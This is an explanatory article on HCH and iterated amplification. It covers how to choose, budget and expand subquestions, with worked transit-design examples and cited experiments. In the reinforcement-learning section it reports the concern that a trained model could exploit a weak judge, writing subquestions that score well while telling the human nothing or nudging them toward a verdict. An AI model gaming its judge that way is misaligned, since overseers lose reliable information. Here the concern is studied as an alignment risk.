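# Choosing which subquestions to expand in HCH and iterated amplification

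## HCH, iterated amplification and the cost of the question tree

HCH and iterated amplification are two linked proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers normally train a question-answering model on answers that people have written or graded. Both proposals are meant for questions too hard for this approach, such as how to redesign a city's transit network, where no single person can write a reliable answer or grade one on sight. They split the hard question into easier subquestions, split those again where necessary, and combine the results to answer the original question. HCH is an idealised version that nobody could build, and iterated amplification is a training method meant to approximate it.

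Splitting a question into subquestions produces a tree that soon grows too large to work through. A person or a rule then has to decide which subquestions are worth expanding.

### HCH and its two forms

HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post first published in January 2016. In his definition, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano thought this was the best precise specification available of a human's "enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

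Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, use the product 384 × 19 to show how a question is split into subquestions and answered. Suppose Hugh can add, but can multiply only very simple numbers. He asks one copy of himself for 300 × 19 and another for 84 × 19. The first copy asks for 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, receives 3,000 and 2,700, and returns 5,700. The second asks for 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, receives 1,520 and 76, and returns 1,596. Hugh adds the two results and answers 7,296. Each copy sees only its own question and the answers to the subquestions it asks.

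The definition alone does not guarantee that this process ever stops. One commenter on Christiano's post observed that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. Hugh needs to answer what he can, split what he can't, and report back when he is stuck. In the commenter's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for each of them. The copy working on the first lemma would need three smaller lemmas, and a copy further down finds one of those easy and sends up a proof. A different commenter worried that the definition might have several solutions, including bad ones such as a machine whose answer brainwashes Hugh into giving that same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless the chains of questions end, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take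 actual work.

HCH has a weak and a strong form, and people have confusingly used the bare name for both. In the weak form, a copy answers one question and is then gone. In the strong form, Hugh can keep a pointer (a reference) to a copy and send it follow-up questions. His messages can also include pointers to large bodies of data or to other copies. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit Ought, makes the case for pointers. Without them, the system could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list over. Pointers let each person open only the part that matters, so the system can in principle run any computation.

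Estimates of what HCH could do in practice are guesses. A reader asked Christiano to imagine ten levels of people, each person with one day to think and ten queries to the level beneath. That makes 1,111,111,111 people, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, and conceded that most people were less optimistic. The reader was doubtful, since one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

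### The amplification and distillation loop

Iterated amplification replaces the copies of Hugh with a trained model. A human, called H in the literature, keeps a role. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the following loop.

1. H reads a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. The model answers the subquestion in a single call, without splitting it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
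3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to produce that answer to the original question directly, in one call.
5. The loop repeats with the improved model.

The first three steps are amplification, in which H can use several calls to the model to answer questions that the model would get wrong alone. The fourth step is distillation, which makes a single call produce the result of many.

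At first the model's answers are useless, so H ignores them and answers the few questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on it for simple subquestions and give slightly better answers to slightly harder questions, which the model also learns. Each improvement in the model improves what H can do with it, so the answers the model is trained to copy are always a little better than its own. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

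Their version trains a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. This imitator then generates the training data, so H does not have to take part in every round. Because the imitator only has to learn these two steps, it should need far fewer human examples than a model learning to solve the whole task.

The method rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with network security. The first is that a person can break a piece of the task into clearly smaller pieces. For example, defending a collection of servers and routers can be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do the smallest pieces unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The splitting need not be efficient.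 Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of the model working under H do 10% better than one copy alone, the model already has something to learn from.

The assumptions are still largely untested on the questions that people care about. The 2018 experiments used toy algorithmic tasks with a program in place of the human. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

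### How fast the tree grows

Suppose every question splits into three subquestions. One level below the top there are 3 questions, then 9, then 27, then 81. With four levels below the top, the tree holds 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. In general, a tree with *b* subquestions per question and *d* levels below the top holds

(*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

questions. A fifth level brings the total to 364, and each further level roughly triples it again. At ten levels there are 88,573.

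Ought allows each worker 15 minutes per task. At that rate 121 questions take about 30 hours, which an organisation could spend on something important. The ten-level tree takes about 22,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work, for one answer. Storing answers for reuse would save some of that time, since the same lemma may turn up in many branches. But speeding up individual steps adds little depth. If a machine took over nine out of every ten questions, about two more levels would bring the human workload back to where it started.

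Replacing whole subtrees does help. In the 121-question tree, each of the three questions just below the top has 39 questions beneath it. A good direct answer to one of those three makes nearly a third of the tree unnecessary.

Distillation does this systematically. Suppose the model can already answer the kind of question at the bottom of the four-level tree. H takes a question from one level higher, gets direct answers to three subquestions from the model, and combines them. After training on enough of these examples, the model can answer the higher-level questions in one call too, and H moves up a level. Four rounds reach the top, and H never works with more than one question and its three subquestions at a time, because the model's answer to each subquestion replaces the whole subtree beneath it. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, one amplified answer took between 3 and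 10 calls each to the model and to the imitator of H, regardless of the depth of the full tree. The work moves into training, where the loop has to cover many questions of every kind, but nobody has to expand the full tree.

But distillation may not work. In the multiplication example, the aim would be a model that returns 384 × 19, or 79,332 × 2,927, in a single call. Evans and colleagues point out that a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct examples, and in amplification it would be learning from its own answers, which is harder. They add that, in general, an exponentially large tree of calls cannot be compressed into one call. They are still hopeful because AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does something similar with the tree of possible moves in Go and chess. Its network plays very well, though not perfectly, and better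 still when the program also searches ahead during play. An imperfect distilled model may be good enough in the same way, particularly if the system can still split a question when the direct answer looks doubtful.

Errors also build up from level to level. Suppose each of the 81 questions at the bottom of the tree is answered correctly 99% of the time, errors are independent, the answers are combined without mistakes, and the top answer depends on all 81 being right. Then the top answer is right only 44% of the time (0.99^81). Few real questions need every subanswer to be right, but Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect on their toy tasks. Amplified answers at one depth were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, because each amplified answer needed several of those to be right.

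Some recent systems skip distillation and run part of the tree every time they answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a recursive language model as one that can open a separate context for a subproblem. The call that handles the subproblem either solves it directly or makes further calls, and it returns only its answer to the parent. This is close to weak HCH with a model in place of Hugh, although nobody designed it to test amplification.

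*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that accuracy fell and delays rose in such systems when recursive calls went only two levels deep. On one retrieval task, the open-weight model DeepSeek v3.2 had to find a made-up "magic number" hidden in a text, and sometimes returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. On another, it took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), in part because it kept launching new calls to check answers it already had. These are selected failures from models that newer ones have since overtaken, and they don't show that depth is inherently harmful. But they are evidence that an extra level can make the answer worse as well as require more calls.

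### Four decisions and three costs

"Choosing subquestions" can mean any of four decisions, and a good rule for one may be a poor rule for another.

Choosing which subquestions to ask is a decision about content. H might divide the transit question into usefulness, cost and risks, or go through the city district by district. If the split leaves out something essential, careful work further down the tree will not recover it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a case in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception in a conversation with an AI assistant. The subtasks brought out what the conversation was about, but none was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Which tasks can usefully be split remains an open question.

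Each subquestion can be answered directly with one model call or expanded into further subquestions, which takes more calls. A selection rule is a procedure for choosing which subquestions to expand and in what order.

Choosing which questions to put to H determines who does the work. This is separate from choosing which questions to expand, though the two are easily confused because both mean putting more effort into a question. H can answer a subquestion without splitting it, and a model that imitates H can split one without any human involvement.

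The choice of which questions to train on affects later answers more than the present one. A subquestion may be worth expanding because the present answer depends heavily on it, yet be a poor training example because nothing like it will come up again. A routine subquestion with little influence on the present answer may still be worth training on if it will recur thousands of times.

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, H's judgment governs only the first of these decisions, what to ask. Within a given round, the model answers every subquestion directly. The method draws both the questions that go to H and the questions used for training at random from a distribution that the designers fix beforehand. This is a reasonable way to run a first experiment, but it leaves the other three decisions almost entirely open.

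Each decision affects the number of calls to H, calls to the model, and wrong answers. Human time is usually the scarcest resource. Training an imitator of H reduces calls to H but increases calls to the model, and it adds wrong answers wherever the imitation is poor. Expanding a subquestion uses more model calls in the hope of fewer wrong answers. There is no natural way to weigh these three quantities against each other, so a designer comparing two rules has to fix some of them, for instance by setting a budget of calls, and see how the rules differ on the rest.

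Wrong answers are the hardest of the three to count because the damage depends on where they occur. Ought notes that if the person at the top of the tree makes a mistake, the overall answer is wrong. A mistake lower down does harm only if the people who use the result fail to catch it, and only to the extent that the result matters to them. We therefore need to measure how much each subquestion matters to the top answer. A subquestion's weight is how much the chance of a correct top answer falls if that subquestion is answered wrongly.

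### An example: two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues give the example question "which of these two designs for a public transit system is better?" They split it into comparing the usefulness of the designs, comparing their total cost, and searching for risks or other problems in each. Each of these parts splits further. Usefulness depends on which needs each design serves well or badly, its capacity and likely ridership, and its general performance, including how often the system will be out of service and how long people will wait. The cost comparison covers construction, maintenance, disruption during building work, and how to weigh costs now against costs in thirty years. Combining the answers takes value judgments as well as facts. Such a question has no answer key, so "right" can be taken to mean the answer that HCH would give.

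Their example has no numbers, so the following table uses invented ones to let selection rules be compared by simple arithmetic. Each entry in the last two columns is the chance of a wrong answer multiplied by the weight, which gives the percentage points lost from the top answer's chance of being right.

| Subquestion | Right if answered directly | Right if expanded | Weight | Loss if answered directly | Loss if expanded |
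|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 90% | 95% | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cost | 60% | 90% | 0.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Risks | 75% | 90% | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| All three | | | | 23.5 | 8.5 |

The weight of 0.5 for risks means that a wrong answer there lowers the chance of a right top answer by 50 percentage points. If losses simply add, and the top answer is always right when all three subanswers are, then

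chance of a right top answer = 1 − the sum of (weight × chance of a wrong subanswer).

With no expansion this gives 100 − 23.5 = 76.5%. With all three subquestions expanded it gives 100 − 8.5 = 91.5%.

Adding the losses is a simplification. It works tolerably well for a comparison of transit designs, because a mistake about maintenance costs will often leave the verdict unchanged. It would be badly wrong for a mathematical proof that needs all of its lemmas. If errors are independent, the chance that every lemma is right is the product of the same accuracies, which is 40.5% without expansion and about 77% with it.

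Each expansion in the example takes 7 model calls. Expanding all three subquestions takes 21 calls and raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points. A budget of 7 calls is enough for one expansion, and 14 is enough for two.

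## Asking subquestions and giving each a budget

The transit example began with its three subquestions already written. In a working system, a person or a model has to think of them, and each one needs a limit on how many calls it may use. A longer list leaves fewer calls for each subquestion, but a shorter list may leave out the most important one.

### Copying H's subquestions or rewarding good ones

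The obvious source of subquestions is H, and a model can be trained to imitate H, as Christiano and colleagues did. The model then starts with sensible ways to split a question, and nobody has to define what makes a subquestion good. But its splits will only be about as good as H's and will have the same blind spots. If H never thinks to ask how long a line will close for building work, the model won't learn to ask either.

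Reinforcement learning might get past that limit. A model tries answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. William Saunders describes how this would work in amplification in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019). M1 is the current model, and M2 is a team of copies of M1 working together. M1 proposes an answer X to a question Y, and M2 then answers "How good is answer X to Y?" Training should lead M1 to the answer that M2 rates highest. Since Y can be "what should we ask about this problem?", the same procedure can train a model to write subquestions.

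Saunders compares two ways of updating M1:

1. **Imitation.** Take M1's own answer as the best so far. Draw more answers from the set of possible ones, have M2 score each, and keep any that beats the best so far. Then train M1 to make the winner more probable.
2. **REINFORCE**, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Draw an answer X from M1, have M2 score it, and change M1 by score × ∇log *p*(X). Here *p*(X) is the probability that M1 gives X, and ∇log *p*(X) is the change to M1's parameters that raises it fastest.

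Suppose M2 gives 0.8 to a subquestion about risks, 0.6 to one about cost and 0.1 to one about the colour of the stations. If the imitation update draws all three, it trains M1 only on the risks question. REINFORCE trains M1 on whichever question it draws, but weights the update eight times as heavily for risks as for colour, so over many draws M1 learns to ask the risks question.

With unlimited computing and perfect distillation, the imitation and REINFORCE updates lead to the same answer. In practice, Saunders expected imitation to learn faster from good human examples and to produce fewer surprises. REINFORCE could do better where the human examples are poor or hard to copy exactly. He was most optimistic about systems that use both.

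Commenters Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that the "imitation" update isn't imitation, since it searches for whatever M2 scores highest. Plain imitation would have M2 answer Y and train M1 to give the same answer. Saunders replied that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including run such a search. Choosing imitation therefore doesn't automatically avoid the risks of heavy optimisation. Designers could tell the human to search only a little, but that might make the system less capable, and they would still have to work out what a "safe limited search" looks like.

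Saunders's example of a learned subquestion comes from a system that plays an Atari video game. The system chooses a move by judging how good each one is, and it judges a move by asking for "the most useful information" about the consequences. Reinforcement learning can train this last step, with the amplified model scoring how useful each piece of information was. Better information leads to better judgments and therefore better moves. In the transit case, the reward would go to whichever subquestion gave H the most useful information for choosing a design. Saunders concluded that such a system could learn to split problems better than the people it started from. He also worried that a long series of updates could take it far from anything those people had demonstrated.

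Wei Dai's more specific worry was that if M2 has any weakness as a judge, a long enough training run will sample an answer X that exploits it, scoring very well without being good. Each reward makes M1 more likely to give that answer again, until M1 gives it almost every time. The exploit could be a subquestion that sounds probing but tells H nothing, or one whose answer nudges H towards a particular verdict. Wei Dai wondered whether quantilization would help. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of ordinary answers instead of always taking the top one.

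Saunders agreed that the problem was real and said it affects imitation as well as reinforcement learning. M2 would have to be robust, and he offered two hopes for making it so, both of which he described as having "IOU status". M2 could check each new candidate more thoroughly as the number of candidates grows, which works only if enough checking exposes every exploit. Or, to avoid accepting a bad answer, M2 could reject many that look good.

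Using more calls on each successive candidate or making M2 stricter would use up part of the budget. If M2 used one call on the first candidate, two on the second and so on, checking 100 candidates would take 5,050 calls instead of 100. A stricter M2 would need no extra calls per candidate, but it would discard good subquestions along with the bad ones.

### Learning to split questions that have an answer key

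Several groups have since used trial and error to train language models to split questions. They avoided the problem of an unreliable judge by choosing questions whose answers they already knew.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split mathematics problems into subquestions without showing it any human examples (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*). The model writes a list of subquestions, and a second model, given the list, tries several times to solve the original problem. The list earns a reward of 1 if it has the right format and at least one attempt reaches the known answer, and 0 otherwise.

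This is a loose test of a split. If the second model could solve a problem 10% of the time unaided, it would succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, so useless subquestions would often earn the full reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that some correct solutions weren't rigorous, because they skipped cases that the subquestions had not mentioned. A reward for the final answer cannot detect such gaps. They also found that specific subquestions helped the solving model get a problem right in one attempt, whereas more abstract ones helped it succeed at least once in several.

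*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to questions about images. The model chooses how many subquestions to write, answers each using the image, and then gives a final answer. Training rewards the model when both the format and the final answer are correct.

A model can also be rewarded for the steps before its answer. In *Faithful in Steps*, Liu, Ru and colleagues (2026) study questions that a system answers by looking up documents. They score each set of subquestions by the share of the necessary passages it retrieves, then train the model to prefer the best-scoring sets to the worst. One test question asks what the person with the most-liked photo on Instagram often holds while performing. An older system's subquestion was which item people most often hold while performing, and it retrieved none of the necessary passages. The trained model's first subquestion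 was who the person is, which retrieved half of them. Its second used the person's name and retrieved the rest. On one benchmark, this training raised the share of answers with supporting citations from 53.8% to 57.5%.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to split questions without copying people. But each reward depends on a known answer or a known set of passages, and nobody has either for the transit question. For that question, the reward would have to come from a judge like M2, and Wei Dai's objection would fully apply.

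### Caps, refunds and the order of work

Each candidate subquestion needs a budget. Ought writes the general problem as a procedure *f*(*x*, *n*) that takes a task *x* and a number *n* and returns a solution after at most *n* calls to H. The simplest version gives H the task once and leaves the rest of the budget unused. Another makes the calls in a chain, with each H reading the task, the previous H's notes and the number of calls left. The recursive version is HCH with a limit of *n* calls in total. Ought wants *n* to be finite so that it can aim to guarantee that each level of answer quality the system could reach at all can be reached with some finite amount of work.

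The recursive version needs a way to stop one branch from using the whole budget. Ought recommends the method from ALBA, Christiano's early scheme for training an aligned model. Whoever asks a subquestion caps the budget for answering it. The reply includes the amount used, and the system deducts only that amount. Suppose H has 14 calls and caps the risks subquestion at 7, but the answer takes only 5. H then has 9 left and can cap the cost subquestion at 7 and still have 2 for a closer look at usefulness. The total can never exceed 14, however deep the tree grows, because no one can give a subquestion more than they have left.

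In Christiano's version, the budget counts small operations, such as viewing an item or sending a message, and might start at a billion. Anyone who runs out must reply at once, though the reply may be an error message that explains the overrun and asks for more. The rule limits the number of operations, but H has to set each cap before seeing how hard the subquestion is. No one has measured how well this works. In *alba* (paulfchristiano), the scheme's code repository, Christiano calls the system theoretical and says it has "a number of deal-breaking problems".

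Refunds are useful only if H asks one subquestion at a time. If H sends out all three transit subquestions together, their caps have to add up to 14, and 2 calls left over from the risks subquestion come back too late to use on the cost subquestion. Asking in sequence also lets H use one answer to write the next question. Ought's *Amplification Revisited*, a programming tutorial, switches from parallel to sequential subquestions for this reason. The Instagram question has to be handled in sequence because H needs the name first. "Which of these two films came out first?" splits into two release dates that two people can look up at the same time.

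Sequential work is slower, and it makes a 15-minute limit hard to enforce when H is a real person. If the clock stops while H waits for a reply, H gets extra time to think. Ought prefers to have one worker handle everything up to the first subquestion and another continue from there, although this loses any thoughts the first worker didn't put in the notes.

Ought also mentions two ways to avoid work. Lazy evaluation answers a subquestion only when the answer is needed, and only in as much detail as the person using it requires. If the search for risks shows that the city can't legally build one of the designs, nobody has to compare their costs. Caching stores each of H's responses and reuses it when the same situation comes up again. The *alba* code includes a simple version, which records what a person did and asks them only in new situations.

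Pointers let a cached response apply to more questions. If H decides what to do with a list without opening the pointer to its contents, the same response works for every possible list. Ought suggests that a model might also learn when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. A subquestion with a stored answer uses none of the budget, so a selection rule should check the cache before dividing the budget. But a wrong stored answer reaches every branch that uses it, so errors in those branches are no longer independent.

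### Workspaces that stay open

In the schemes so far, H writes subquestions and notes in a workspace, which closes once H replies, so any mistake in it stays there. Ought describes an alternative in which workspaces persist. Every question starts with an empty answer, and the system repeatedly shows a workspace to someone who makes a small improvement or passes. The system marks a workspace as stale, meaning that someone needs to look at it again, when the wording of its question or the answer to one of its subquestions changes.

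Persistence makes it much harder to choose what to work on. Previously, exactly one workspace was waiting for H at any moment. Now every workspace in the tree is a candidate, and H can't choose between them because each H sees only one. Ought therefore concludes that an algorithm has to choose which workspace gets edited next, but doesn't propose one. It says only that the choice might have a big effect on efficiency, and that cycling through all the workspaces repeatedly may be good enough to reach high-quality answers eventually.

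"Eventually" could be a long time, because each pass through the 121-question tree would take another 30 hours. Two-thirds of that time would go to the questions at the bottom, whether or not their answers still affect anything. A better rule would favour stale workspaces, and among those, the ones with the most weight.

Ought's best guess is to start each subquestion with a small share of the budget and increase it later. An increase marks the workspace as stale, so somebody returns to it and uses the extra calls. Workspaces can also return unused budget. This suits the problem better than a single cap because H can look at a first answer that used few calls before allocating more for a better one. This approach still needs a rule for choosing which share to increase.

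### Dividing a budget in proportion to uncertainty

One simple rule gives more to the subquestions that the model is less sure about. Liu and colleagues use the formula

*n*ᵢ = *N* × *E*ᵢ / (sum of all *E*),

where *N* is the total budget, *n*ᵢ is the share of subquestion *i*, and *E*ᵢ is the uncertainty about it. Their budget consists of retrieved passages instead of calls. For each subquestion, a model scores how relevant every passage is, and the system turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *E*ᵢ is the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is highest when all the passages look equally good. A subquestion with one clear source should therefore keep few passages, and one with many rival sources should keep more.

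The benefit was slight. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of their system, each with and without the formula, on two benchmarks and three measures. The formula helped in seven of the twelve comparisons and hurt in four, never by more than about one percentage point.

One possible reason is that the relevance scores lie between 0 and 1, and the step that turns them into probabilities shrinks the differences between them. If one of 20 passages is certainly relevant and the other 19 are certainly irrelevant, the entropy is 2.95. If all 20 look the same, it is 3.00. The formula therefore gives almost equal shares in these two cases.

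The rule has other problems when the budget is counted in calls. The table below divides 14 calls among the transit subquestions, using the entropy of whether the direct answer is right, which is 0.97 bits for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

| Subquestion | Right if answered directly | Entropy (bits) | Calls by entropy | Calls by entropy × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 90% | 0.47 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
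| Cost | 60% | 0.97 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Risks | 75% | 0.81 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

Dividing the budget by entropy alone gives the subquestion about cost more calls than the one about risks, although a wrong answer about risks does far more damage. It also gives no subquestion the 7 calls needed for an expansion, so the whole budget could be used up without expanding anything. Multiplying entropy by weight puts risks ahead of cost and provides enough calls for one expansion, but it leaves more than 6 calls in shares too small for another.

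High uncertainty is also a poor sign that more work will help, since some questions stay uncertain however long a model thinks about them. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Plan and Budget*, try to allow for this. They assume that the reducible uncertainty about a subquestion falls as *c*/*b*^β, where *b* is the number of tokens spent on it, *c* is the starting uncertainty, and a higher β means that the uncertainty falls more easily. The best division of the budget then gives each subquestion a share proportional to

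(*c*β)^(1/(β+1)).

With *c* = 1, this is 1.00 for a hard subquestion with β = 1, 1.32 at β = 4, and 1.23 at β = 10. The middle one gets the most, and Lin and colleagues conclude that very hard subquestions should get less than moderately hard ones. But if *c* is above about 7.4 for all of them, the share falls steadily as β rises, and the hardest subquestion gets the most.

Nobody can observe *c* or β directly, so their working system sets budgets more simply. A small language model rates the difficulty of each subquestion, and a schedule shifts tokens towards the earlier ones, where the model is still deciding how to approach the problem. This method gave the best balance of accuracy and token use on mathematics and travel planning. On simpler instruction-following tasks, an even split or one based on difficulty alone usually worked well.

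*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) supports a more modest version of the idea. When a model is confident about the next step in its reasoning, the alternatives it generates tend to be paraphrases of each other, so the method explores fewer of them and keeps the full budget for uncertain steps.

### Spending each call where it adds most

A second rule looks at what the next call would add. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, apply it to a model that can try the same question several times. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. One more try raises that chance by

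(1 − *p*)^*k* − (1 − *p*)^(*k*+1) = *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*.

After *k* tries at a question, the gain from another try is the chance that the first *k* fail and the next one succeeds. The greedy rule gives the next try to the question with the largest gain, updates that question's gain, and repeats until the budget runs out. Since each question's gain only shrinks with more tries, no other division of the budget has a larger total gain.

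For the three transit subquestions, the gains in percentage points are:

| Subquestion | *p* | First try | Second try | Third try | Fourth try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.90 | 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cost | 0.60 | 60 | 24 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Risks | 0.75 | 75 | 18.8 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

With six tries, the rule gives one to usefulness, three to cost and two to risks. Damani and colleagues were dividing effort among separate requests from different users, so each question counted equally. In a question tree, each subquestion's gains should be multiplied by its weight, which results in two tries for each.

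On mathematics problems, the method matched the results of an even split with 25–50% less computation at moderate and high budgets. The results for code were mixed because the rule is sensitive to small errors in *p*. Half of the coding problems were ones the model never solved. If the system predicts a 1% chance of success for such a problem, each further try appears to add nearly one percentage point to the chance of solving it. For a question with a true *p* of 0.6, the gain from another try falls below that after five tries, so the rule starts giving tries to the unsolved problem instead. Damani and colleagues reduced the effect of these errors by grouping problems of similar predicted difficulty and giving every problem in a group the same number of tries.

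Good estimates of *p* therefore matter a great deal. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, note that the rule needs the chance that a model will solve a question at all, not the chance that one particular answer is right. They estimated it with a probe, a small add-on that reads the model's internal state before it answers, and using the probe's estimates gave better allocations than an even split. But a probe trained on one subject often failed on another. For one model, a probe trained on school mathematics had an average squared error of 0.86 on factual questions (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible). A question tree that mixes engineering, finance and law would need a more reliable estimator.

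The rule also assumes that someone can recognise a right answer, because it counts a question as solved when one try is correct, even if the other nine are wrong. Damani and colleagues could check answers because they had test cases for the code and an answer key for the mathematics. They acknowledge that such checks "will generally not be available".

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the same formula without a checker and takes a majority vote among the tries. The system answers every question twice. It stops on questions where the two answers agree and divides the remaining tries evenly among the rest. Across five models, this raised accuracy by 2.3 points over an even split when the average was four tries per question. The advantage had largely disappeared at an average of sixteen tries.

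Part of the reason is that a vote can make things worse. Nguyen shows that, when there are two possible answers, extra tries help only if *p* is above one half. Take a subquestion with *p* = 0.4:

| Tries | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |

The formula counts the rise from 40% to 92% as progress and keeps allocating budget to it, while the answer that H receives gets less reliable. Agreement can also mislead, because if the model makes the same mistake twice, Nguyen's system treats the question as settled and gives it no more budget. Many subquestions can't be decided by a vote at all. For example, five lists of the risks of a transit design will differ in length, wording and emphasis, so there is no majority answer.

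### Fourteen calls on the transit question

Where nobody can check a subanswer, the gain that matters is the improvement in the answer that H will actually use. For each transit subquestion, this is the loss if answered directly minus the loss if expanded. The rule is to take the largest gain first:

| Step | Gain | Calls used so far | Chance of a right top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything directly | | 0 | 76.5% |
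| Expand risks | 7.5 points | 7 | 84.0% |
| Expand cost | 6.0 points | 14 | 90.0% |
| Expand usefulness | 1.5 points | 21 | 91.5% |

A budget of 14 calls is enough to expand the risks and cost subquestions, which gives 90%. Another 7 calls would add only 1.5 points, and whether to use them depends on the stopping rule. With only 7 calls, a rule based on uncertainty alone would expand cost first and reach 82.5% instead of 84%. Splitting 14 calls evenly would give each subquestion fewer than 5, which isn't enough to expand any of them.

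Expanding the subquestion with the largest gain first gives the best result here because every expansion takes the same number of calls and the losses add up to the total loss. If expansions took different numbers of calls, a designer would compare gains per call, which is usually a good guide but can leave part of the budget unused.

If the losses don't add, even the best order for expanding the subquestions can change. For a proof that needs all three subanswers, expanding the risks subquestion first would raise the chance of success from 40.5% to 48.6%, but expanding the cost subquestion first would raise it to about 61%. The least reliable subanswer now matters most, and fixed weights no longer describe the problem.

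Both calculations also assume that the 90% accuracy of an expanded answer about risks is known before the question is expanded. A real system would not have this number, so its designer would have to estimate it from earlier expansions of similar questions.

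## Deciding whether to answer directly or decompose further

A budget limits how much work a question can receive, but it doesn't determine whether a particular subquestion needs any. For each subquestion, the system has to either accept the model's direct answer or expand the subquestion, and it should sometimes stop expanding while it still has calls left.

### Expanding everything to a fixed depth

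The simplest selection rule is to limit the depth of decomposition. In Ought's programming tutorial *Recursive amplification*, every question comes with a depth. At depth 0, the model answers directly. At depth 1, it writes subquestions, answers each of them directly, and then uses those answers to answer the original question. At depth 2, the subquestions get subquestions of their own, because the program subtracts only one from the depth at each level.

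If the model always decomposes a question into three subquestions, it uses one call to write them, one to give the final answer, and however many calls it takes to answer the three subquestions. The total is 1 call at depth 0, where the model answers directly, and 5, 17, 53 and 161 calls at depths 1 to 4.

In the transit example, going from depth 1 to depth 2 takes another 21 calls and raises the chance of a right answer from 76.5% to 91.5%. A third of those calls go to the question of usefulness and add only 1.5 percentage points. Depth 2 can also be too shallow. Weighing costs now against costs in thirty years may need several more levels, while finding the length of a proposed tunnel needs none. If a designer raises the depth for the first question, the tunnel question is also split unnecessarily.

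The best depth varies with the task and the model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* gives these scores, in per cent, for two open-weight models at three fixed depths:

| Task | Model | No recursion | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a number hidden in a text | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Find a number hidden in a text | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Classify and count many entries | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
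| Classify and count many entries | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Each score comes from one run of 20 questions. The 0 is misleading because DeepSeek found the answers but wrote them in the wrong format. Formatting may therefore explain much of the only result in the table that favours recursion.

Splitting a question can do harm because the split may be wrong. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) includes a manual check of 120 splits written by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. Of these, 103 stayed consistent with the original question and kept its chain of reasoning, so about one in seven failed before anyone had answered a subquestion.

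Choosing when to split also takes time. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) compares three approaches to turning questions into database queries. Answering directly took 6.1 seconds, splitting selectively took 12.8, and always splitting took 20.3. Neither kind of splitting was consistently more accurate than answering directly. Selective splitting avoided about half of the delay added by always splitting, but answering everything directly would have been better on this task.

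Ought leaves the adaptive version as an exercise in which the reader lets the model decide whether to answer or ask another subquestion, removes the depth limit, and sees how deep the decomposition goes.

### A fast answer and a slow one

In 2019, Evans and colleagues outlined an adaptive scheme for amplification. The fast process produces a direct answer, and the slow process uses amplification with at most *n* calls to the same model. The system always runs the fast process, then decides whether to run the slow one too. Each problem specifies a penalty for using time or computation, which the system has to weigh against the slow process's greater accuracy.

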